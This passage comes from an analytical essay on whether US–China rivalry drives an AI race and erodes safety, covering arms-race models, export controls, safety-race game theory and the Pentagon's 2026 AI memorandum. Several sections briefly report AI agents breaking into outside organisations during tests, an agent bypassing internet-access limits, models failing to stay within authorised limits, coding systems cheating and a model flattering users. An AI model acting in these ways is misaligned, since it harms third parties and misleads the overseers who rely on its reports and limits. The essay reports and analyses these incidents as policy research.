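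People who profit from a claim can still be right, and there is some evidence on the other side. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Neither is strong evidence of a race to AGI, since a bank can put that much into ordinary AI businesses and a government might restrict travel simply because it fears spies. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

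A government planning a secret AGI project wouldn't announce it in a five-year plan, and no public document could disprove that such a project exists. But the data centres would be hard to hide.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese developers have too few advanced chips and too little capital to bet everything on compute. This partly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument but also raises the strongest objection to it. If Ng is right, the developers' modest spending may reflect these shortages more than what they want. Ó hÉigeartaigh would look right if China had plenty of chips and still used most of its compute to run AI in factories and hospitals, but much less so if it started enormous training runs.

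For now the public evidence favours him on AGI. The two militaries may still be competing, which would be consistent with his argument. In Richardson's terms, China's reaction to American frontier development seems weak so far, which puts the United States closer to the last column of the table, where one state reacts alone.

### How the story could come true

A false belief about a rival can change what the rival does. Suppose *g* and *m* are again 1, and China's real effort is 1 and isn't a reaction to anyone. The United States reacts at 0.5. With accurate information its effort would be 1.5, but it believes China's effort is 5, so it settles at 3.5. This alarms China, which also starts to react at 0.5 and raises its effort to 2.75. The American estimate is still far too high, but the people who made it can now point to a real and rapid Chinese increase. Even if the United States later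 corrects its estimate, both states settle at 2, which is more than either would have chosen before the mistake.

American language about an AI race may already be weakening the people in Beijing who would argue against one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns safety more than speed.

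An online essay, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, points out that American actions can provoke reactions from other countries. A project to gain a decisive strategic advantage might look like a good bet only because those reactions have been left out.

The belief could also be wrong in a less harmful way. If Chinese leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, they may dismiss American talk of it as hype and keep putting AI into factories. They might then react only when an American model does something alarming, such as breaking into their networks. They would be reacting to the model's actual abilities, whether or not Silicon Valley had convinced them that superintelligence was possible.

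### Export controls and their loosening

The United States has also tried to slow China down. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly on the reasoning that AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

In Richardson's equations, an export control raises the rival's cost term, *m*. Suppose that both states have a reaction coefficient of 0.5 and each makes an effort of 2. If controls raise China's *m* from 1 to 1.5, its effort falls to 1.2, and the American effort falls to 1.6 because the United States has less to react to. So an export control could slow a race. But China may also resent the control and decide that it must have its own chip industry. If this raises China's *g* from 1 to 2, both efforts return to 2. These numbers are invented, but both effects are possible, and whether controls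 slow China in the long run depends on which is larger.

The Trump administration has loosened the controls several times, most notably for Nvidia's H200 chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the expectation that AGI would arrive soon harmful and more or less disproved, according to Transformer. If he is right, the US has less reason to deny China chips and more reason to sell as many as possible, a view Nvidia shares.

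Probasco and colleagues at CSET found evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American hardware. They conclude that looser controls will help China's military. McFaul and Bresnick, also at CSET, made that case in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026, two days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss a package of bills to tighten the controls.

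CSET isn't neutral. Transformer reports that several of the people behind the 2022 controls had worked at CSET, and that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, has funded it. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, so its money supports both researchers who want to restrict China's access to chips and a publication that attacks the idea of a race.

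Rendall and colleagues pointed out that the loosening is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. It makes more sense if officials see the competition as commercial and military, and want Chinese customers to depend on American products.

### Copying the leader

Chip controls matter less if China can copy American models cheaply. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The developer needs only enough access to ask the teacher many questions, not its files. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Sebastian Elbaum (2026) calls distillation a major reason the American lead has shrunk. He cites a Stanford report which found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on Arena, a public leaderboard, fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

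He may be overstating how cheap copying is. His example is a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers spent $600 training a model to follow instructions, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started from Llama, so the $600 covered only the last step. A Chinese developer still needs a good model of its own to start from. Distillation also can't explain the whole change in the gap, since Chinese engineers have made progress of their own. And a small gap on a public leaderboard doesn't mean the models are equally good at military work.

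Spies can take more than distillation can, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead brief.

Developers of open-weight models publish the files for anyone to download and run, so rivals can use them without stealing anything. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and the Lowy Institute notes that American technology companies sometimes use them, so China and the United States each gain from the other's work. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price.

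These leaks are another way American acceleration can speed up China. If Chinese developers train on the answers of a better American model, Chinese AI improves sooner, even if the Chinese government is no more alarmed and nobody there spends more. Moretti and colleagues found something similar in defence research, where one country's spending led companies in other countries to do more research. With AI, though, a follower that can copy may choose to spend less on its own research. Chinese AI would then improve along with America's while China's own effort fell, and an observer who looked only at Chinese models would wrongly conclude that China was spending more to compete.

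### What a leaking lead is worth

Lawfare published an argument against the race metaphor, based partly on AI knowledge being "leaky" and the competition having no finish line. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, an American superintelligence would probably not stay American for long unless its advantage was immediately decisive. The United States also lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. If these arguments are right, coming first is worth much less than advocates of a race assume.

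If a rival can quickly copy released models, a government has less reason to race openly and more reason to keep its models secret. Suppose that a government pays to get a model five months before its rival would have built one. If the rival can copy the model a month after its release, the government has paid for a five-month lead but gets only one month, so it should be less willing to pay next time. If it keeps the model secret for those five months, it keeps the whole lead.

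Elbaum recommends that the Pentagon place liaison officers inside frontier companies and, when those officers see a breakthrough coming, arrange a period of exclusive military use before the public release. A short delay might cost a company little, but a long one would be expensive, because companies fund their next model partly by selling the current one, and a secret model earns only what the government pays for it. So a state that wants both secrecy and speed would have to replace a lot of private money with its own.

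Exclusive military access would also make it harder for China to track American AI development. Chinese officials can now learn a lot about American AI by using the products. If a company released nothing for six months, they wouldn't know whether it had run into technical trouble or had given the Pentagon a system they should fear.

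## Why would a race reduce the effort spent on safety?

A developer who is afraid of coming second can save time by testing less, which gives the other developers more reason to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. The teams in the model are rational and would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone, but most still take risks.

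### The model

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but as *e* rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for it as a disaster.

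*μ* determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. If *μ* is 1, complete safety sets a team back by as much as the whole gap between the best possible team and the worst. If *μ* is 10, it sets the team back by only a tenth of that gap, so skipping precautions does little to help a weak team catch up.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. This is less strange than it sounds, since a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All *n* teams then face the same choice and pick the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

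- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

A team keeps cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, the gain never exceeds the loss, so every team chooses complete safety.

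For two teams with *μ* = 1, the formula becomes *s* = 1/(2*e*). Both teams are completely safe at an enmity of 0.5, but at an enmity of 1 they choose a safety level of 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time.

### What the teams know about each other

A team that knows its own capability, *x*, can adjust its safety to it. A strong team can take more precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team has to cut safety to have a chance. With two teams, each team's best safety level is *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). The stronger team wins, and its capability averages two-thirds when *μ* is 1, so the average risk of disaster is 1 − 2/(3(1 + *e*)), or 56% at an enmity of 0.5 and 67% at an enmity of 1.

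If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between teams, *e*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, for a payoff just under that. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2, it would choose a safety level of 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5, but only 0.2 at an enmity of 1.

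The table gives the risk of disaster in each case with *μ* = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, military rivalry raises enmity. A company that loses a race to release a product can usually still sell its own version, so its enmity may be moderate. A government that expects the winner to dominate everyone else has an enmity close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success, though some governments might feel that way about an enemy.

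The table also shows how information can increase the risk. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always the safest, because they can't tell whether a gamble would help them. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on *μ*. In the table, public knowledge is safer for two moderate rivals, but for two bitter enemies with *μ* = 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

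### What the model leaves out

The model is useful for working out whether a change would raise or lower the risk, but these percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows *μ* or *e* for AI.

The model also leaves out change over time. Each team chooses its level of safety once, before the race is decided, so it can't wait for better safety research, slow down after a rival's accident, or repair a fault after release. The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although in practice a developer in third place might also release something dangerous. It also assumes that all teams have the same enmity towards each other, whereas an American company presumably minds losing to another American company less than Washington minds losing to Beijing.

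The most doubtful assumption is that safety always slows development. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, accepts that safer designs can reduce performance. For example, an AI that has to reason in language people can read might be slower or less capable. But the paper also recommends looking for designs that improve both safety and performance, and notes that nobody wants an unsafe agent. In the model, a safety method that slowed teams less would work like a larger *μ*, and the teams would take fewer risks.

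The risk of getting caught can make it unprofitable to ignore safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds, in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed. In each round, a team that ignores safety may be found out, in which case it sells nothing. Suppose there are two teams and ignoring safety doubles a team's speed. If one team ignores safety while its rival stays safe, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. But if its chance of being found out is more than one in four, it can expect to earn less than by staying safe, even before counting the risk of disaster.

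### Waiting, falling behind and getting lucky

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the race by letting two states learn about a technology as they go. Each can use the technology now or wait to understand its dangers better. A state that uses it early may find that it doesn't work, and the state that is behind may catch up.

In this race, a gap between the two states can be more dangerous than no gap. The weaker state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, provided that enmity is moderate or it is far behind. But a bitter enemy that is only slightly behind is willing to gamble, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A policy that keeps a hostile rival just behind, as American limits on chip exports might do to China, could therefore make that rival more reckless.

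*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People playing a game have much less at stake than a government and fewer advisers to dissuade them from taking risks, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how people react to falling behind than of what China would do.

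Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. Suppose the most powerful version of a weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a weaker version with a 5% chance. Engineers then halve the risk of the powerful version, and both states switch to it. Each use now carries a 15% risk, three times as much as before. Further improvements would eventually bring the risk below the original 5%.

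Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the single choice of the original model but added luck, so a better score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). They call *m* decisiveness, because it determines how much a small lead affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and over 99% if *m* is 50.

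Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because when decisiveness is low, luck will probably outweigh the advantage gained by skipping a test. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches 6, and more dangerous after that. This gives some support to Kreps's case for an open race, provided that no state can be confident that a small lead will win.

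The other change, which lets the loser's tests cause a disaster too, reduces safety because each state controls only part of the danger but still bears the full burden of its own precautions. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and both states are equally responsible for the outcome, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI than the original assumption, because the companies just behind the leader also test and release powerful models.

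Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results by contrasting the space race, which became urgent once Sputnik made Soviet progress public, with South Africa's nuclear programme, which stayed hidden and didn't prompt its rivals to build more weapons. These cases don't test the model, because nobody has measured how decisive either race was, and during the missile gap secrecy did prompt a rival to build more weapons.

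### Does greater danger make racers stop?

Fear of a disaster could restrain a race even without an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk is low but will not race if it is high. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) explains why a high risk might not be enough to make a firm stop development. If stopping would remove the danger, a greater danger makes the firm stop sooner. But some dangers remain after development stops because existing models are still in use, so the decision depends on how much danger the next model would add. If existing models already carry a 20% chance of disaster each year and the next one would not change that figure, a firm has no safety reason to hold it back. People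 who already live with a severe risk also have less of a future to protect, so they may accept additional risk more easily.

This result means that a serious warning may not end the race. A government told that AI is very dangerous could feel that it has little left to lose, but it has a reason to stop if the warning is that the next model would be much more dangerous than the current one.

### An unreliable weapon is a bad weapon

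Armed forces have a selfish interest in weapons that work, which is a good reason to doubt that a race would drive safety to zero. But the original model already includes some of this self-interest, since a team that causes a disaster gets nothing. Its teams still take risks when they think caution would let a team they fear win.

Brundage accepts that slow purchasing, dislike of risk and a preference for human control may delay military use of AI. But he thinks that being much more careful than other states will eventually put a state at too great a disadvantage. If the enemy already has an AI system, a commander may prefer one that fails one time in twenty to having none.

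An AI system can also perform reliably in tests without being aligned. Brundage gives the example of systems that write code to win users' acceptance without solving the problem. He argues that it is becoming easier to build a system that can identify what people want, but that making sure it acts on those wishes is harder. A military that tests for accuracy could buy a misaligned system without realizing it. The military's self-interest is a stronger reason to fix faults that appear early and hurt the user than faults that are rare or mostly hurt other people.

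Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that perfect obedience would remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they consider. An AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still help them seize power or frighten a rival into attacking first. People could also hand over control to AI gradually because anyone who refused would lose out. A more reliable weapon might make some of these outcomes more likely.

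### Can a state spend its lead on safety?

The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it for safety. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the rivals. Safety therefore rises with the lead but falls as enmity grows. A leader that frightened its rival enough to double *e* would need twice the lead to be as safe as before.

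Racing to gain a lead also uses up time that safety researchers need. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to study each level of capability before a stronger system replaces it. If three generations of models would normally take a year each, and a race cuts this to six months each, safety researchers lose 18 months. If the state wins a nine-month lead and spends all of it on safety, they are still nine months short.

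Nine months with the most advanced model might be worth more than 18 months with older ones, especially if the model can do some of the safety research itself. This is the best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, but nobody can yet tell how strong it is. Saving time for the end makes sense if most of the important problems appear only in the final generation of models, but the lost time matters more if researchers need years to develop their methods or must also persuade legislators and foreign governments, which better AI doesn't speed up much.

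A lead also doesn't help safety unless the leader is able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as the newest system's capabilities stay within the range its developers can handle. Many safety researchers work on tests that would warn developers when they are about to leave that range, but developers in a race may carry on despite the warning.

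A state that plans to race first and be careful later may also lose its lead before it finishes the safety work, because a rival could steal its model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally place AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means being able to keep out the best-resourced state attackers. If a rival steals the model during the safety pause, the leader has to end the pause or fall behind by continuing it. They admit that companies may reduce this risk by improving their security, perhaps with AI's help.

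### Deregulation in the name of rivalry

Governments can also reduce safety work by removing the rules that require it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to beat its rivals. Trump described AI safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also warned about authoritarian governments that used AI for military and intelligence purposes.

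The companies used similar language. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy would decide the outcome of a global competition. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states. Supporters said the ban was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it didn't become law.

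This is the clearest evidence that rivalry between states affects civilian AI safety, because the politicians gave that rivalry as their reason. It is weaker evidence of what moved them, since companies have commercial reasons to oppose rules and would probably lobby against them even if China had no AI industry. A company can also keep testing voluntarily after a rule is removed, though doing so puts it at a greater disadvantage if its competitors stop.

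Abiri argues that giving up safety rules doesn't even speed up development much. He says well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty and help companies plan, and he draws partly on research into environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. Pollution limits may be a poor guide to AI, where a two-month delay can matter more than it does in car manufacturing. But if he is right, the race model no longer explains why anyone would give up the rules. Rational teams don't take large risks for small gains in speed, so governments would have to be overestimating how much safety rules slow development or responding to lobbyists.

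### A weaker pledge

Companies' safety promises have also come to depend more on what competitors do. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He also found that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

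Part of that change could be due to companies learning to test more efficiently. Brundage replies that they would then be catching more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much, and users reported that several coding systems cheated. His argument isn't conclusive, because newer models may have more faults to find.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under its new policy it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is almost the leader's rule in the model when capabilities are public, because a team without a lead can't put effort into safety without risking the race. The policy also adopts Aschenbrenner's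 argument, except that it never requires a pause from a company that never gets far enough ahead.

The policy took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. The shared date is weak evidence of a connection, because the new condition is about Anthropic's competitors and Anthropic rejected the ultimatum.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, both companies acted in ways that a simple race to the bottom would not predict. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

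Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that this pause was much broader and covered the company's most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new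 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Two leading competitors therefore accepted delays for the sake of safety while racing each other, without waiting for a law or treaty. This is strong evidence against the idea that competition always reduces safety. OpenAI's shelved model is the best example, because the company lost a product it could have sold.

But the summer pauses were short, and both companies had already failed by the time they paused. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest run. If OpenAI had done enough safety work earlier, its agents might never have reached Hugging Face. Anthropic was also holding back some work that summer, so OpenAI may have lost less ground than if it had paused alone. The pauses fit models in which racers can learn, wait or get caught, and are hard to explain with a model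 in which each team chooses its level of safety only once.

### Commercial pressure and military pressure

Nearly all of this evidence is about companies competing with each other, and the most important of these companies are American. None of it shows a developer skipping a particular safety test because of competition with China. If commercial competition is the main cause, these companies would keep neglecting safety even if the United States and China ended their rivalry.

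In the model, commercial competition looks like a race with many teams and moderate enmity, while a contest between two states has few teams and high enmity. When teams have no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster is 60% for five teams with an enmity of 0.5 and 50% for two teams with an enmity of 1. So a government that merged its developers into one project might reduce the danger, even if the two states had more enmity than the companies did. If state hostility were added to an unchanged commercial race, with five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk would be 80%.

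Merging developers would help less if it also made mistakes easier to hide. Customers can leave a company whose product fails, and outsiders can report what its systems do to them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a secret military project had lost control of its agents in the same way, the victim might have blamed a foreign government, and the project's managers would have had much less reason to admit it or to stop.

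## Have armed forces loosened their checks on AI to gain speed?

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and told officials that "speed wins". He gave America's adversaries as a reason for haste and listed testing among the obstacles, which is close to what the argument about racing predicts.

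### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes him to mean the alignment of AI systems. If so, the Pentagon has accepted that some of its AI won't do what its users intend. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about how fast the department learns, so he may have meant partly that projects shouldn't wait until everyone agrees.

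His other instructions are clearer. Officials must approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" and remove "blockers", which include test and evaluation, certification, contracting, and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any of these requirements that isn't set by law. In a speech at SpaceX a few days later, Hegseth said "we are blowing up" these barriers, as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

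Hegseth also wanted the newest frontier models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A newer model is often more capable and reliable than the one it replaces, but people know less about it. An office that adopts it within a month has little time to find the faults that matter in its own work, and a few months later it has to start again with the next model.

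The "any lawful use" clause removes an outside check on the Pentagon. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put it into every contract for AI services, and it became the main issue in the dispute with Anthropic. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* warned contractors that the clause could conflict with the safety limits companies normally put on their products. Without those limits, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change, restrict how it uses a model.

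The memorandum also changes project leaders' incentives. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how many people use it and how it affects missions, and to rank projects by speed and impact. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. The unclassified text contains no similar requirement to count errors. Project leaders who finish late will appear in a monthly report, which gives them a reason to skip tests, and they may never learn of the faults those tests would have found.

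### The rules that still bind

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes them as responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability. Reliability requires testing a system across its expected uses, and governability requires a way to switch it off. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and a 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks.

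These earlier rules were also meant to increase speed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon expected responsible AI to speed up adoption, because soldiers are quicker to use a system they trust. Hegseth kept the term but redefined it as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully, and he dropped "equitable AI" as social ideology. He didn't repeal the principles of reliability or governability by name, but he told the AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with his memorandum.

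Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is stricter. The current version, from January 2023, requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. The directive isn't a law, so Hegseth's board might claim the power to waive parts of it. It also has a large gap, because its special review mostly doesn't apply to a frontier model that only recommends targets. A person still orders the strike, so the model isn't an autonomous weapon.

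On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) said this could radically change how the United States approaches warfare with AI. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller change and warns that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 version applies until the Pentagon issues a replacement.

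| Rule | Source of its authority | Position after the 2026 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles (2020) and tenets (2021) | Memoranda by Pentagon leaders | Guidance, with a new meaning for "responsible AI" |
| Directive on autonomous weapons (2023) | Pentagon policy | Applies until the Pentagon replaces it |
| Manual for testing AI-enabled systems (2024) | Pentagon policy | Applies, but the board may be able to waive parts |
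| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 | Law | Binds the Pentagon, and the board can't waive it |
| Laws of war | Treaties and US law | Bind the Pentagon, and the board can't waive them |

The law also requires operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production. That rule suits missiles and aircraft better than AI model subscriptions, which may never count as major weapons programmes. Checks on the frontier models that the Pentagon is adopting fastest therefore depend more on rules it can waive.

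Trump's June memorandum also cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance that went with it, which had banned some uses and required extra checks on others. Trump gave officials 90 days to write new governance rules.

### Thirty days or six months

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) found that software normally waits three to six months or longer for permission to run on a military network. To meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline, the armed forces would have to cut that wait by at least two-thirds. Courtney, a naval officer, also notes that an Army system approved for office networks needs separate approval for use in the field.

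The armed forces could gain some speed without testing less. Each service sets its own standard of evidence for AI, so the Navy doesn't have to accept the Air Force's tests. If the Air Force has approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers start again. A shared standard would let them reuse part of the Air Force's work, though they would still need some new tests for the turbines. The Barrier Removal Board can only deal with delays one at a time, after they occur. Courtney recommends a standing approval route with stricter evidence for riskier uses.

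Faster approval could also mean that testing work is skipped. The Pentagon's testing manual requires government testers to use data that the contractor didn't use to train the model, since a model can score well on examples it has already seen. Preparing such data takes time, especially when two services label the same objects differently. Waiving this step would save weeks without making the system's reported results look any worse.

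### Too few people to check

Only someone who understands what a test would have found can responsibly skip it. The Pentagon's purchasing staff has been shrinking through retirements, buyouts and job cuts, so fewer people are left who might question a waiver. Under the memorandum, they are also expected to judge models by "objectivity", which it doesn't define.

The office for responsible AI was understaffed before Hegseth wrote his memorandum. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The GAO doubts that the Pentagon will fill the empty posts.

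In May 2025 Hegseth also cut staff for independent testing, ordering the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink by about half, to 46 people. Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed forces to judge their own weapons. Hegseth said the cuts removed work that was redundant or not required by law. Seven months later, his AI strategy increased the number of systems that would need testing.

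In December 2025, a month before the strategy, the GAO found that Pentagon testing policies fell short of good practice. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) lists the areas where the policies were weak, including early involvement of testers and repeated testing during development. So the January memorandum can't explain most of the weakness in Pentagon testing, some of which came from years of unfinished work under two administrations.

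The GAO also surveyed officials building ten AI systems, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the system's requirements didn't match the responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten systems are a small sample, since the Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

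Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said the 2021 tenets were in a memo rather than a formal instruction. Hegseth's strategy is also a memo, but it comes with deadlines, monthly reports and threats to budgets, so it is probably much more effective than the tenets at changing what people do.

### What happened to the seven projects

Hegseth chose seven projects to set the pace for the rest of the department. One would develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another would turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". He wanted initial demonstrations within six months, by 9 July.

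Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the Pentagon missed this deadline and gave no public account of the projects' progress. They agree with Hegseth that many of the old barriers had to go, but criticize him for removing them without adding the staff, training and test facilities that new AI needs. On 1 May, for example, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

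GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform and one of the seven projects, grew from 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder. The June figure is about half of the Pentagon's roughly three million military and civilian personnel. Much of the use is office work. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that AI drafted a report to Congress in five hours, a job that would otherwise take his staff 200 hours. Congress requires many of these reports to help it oversee the Pentagon, so an AI error in one could weaken that oversight.

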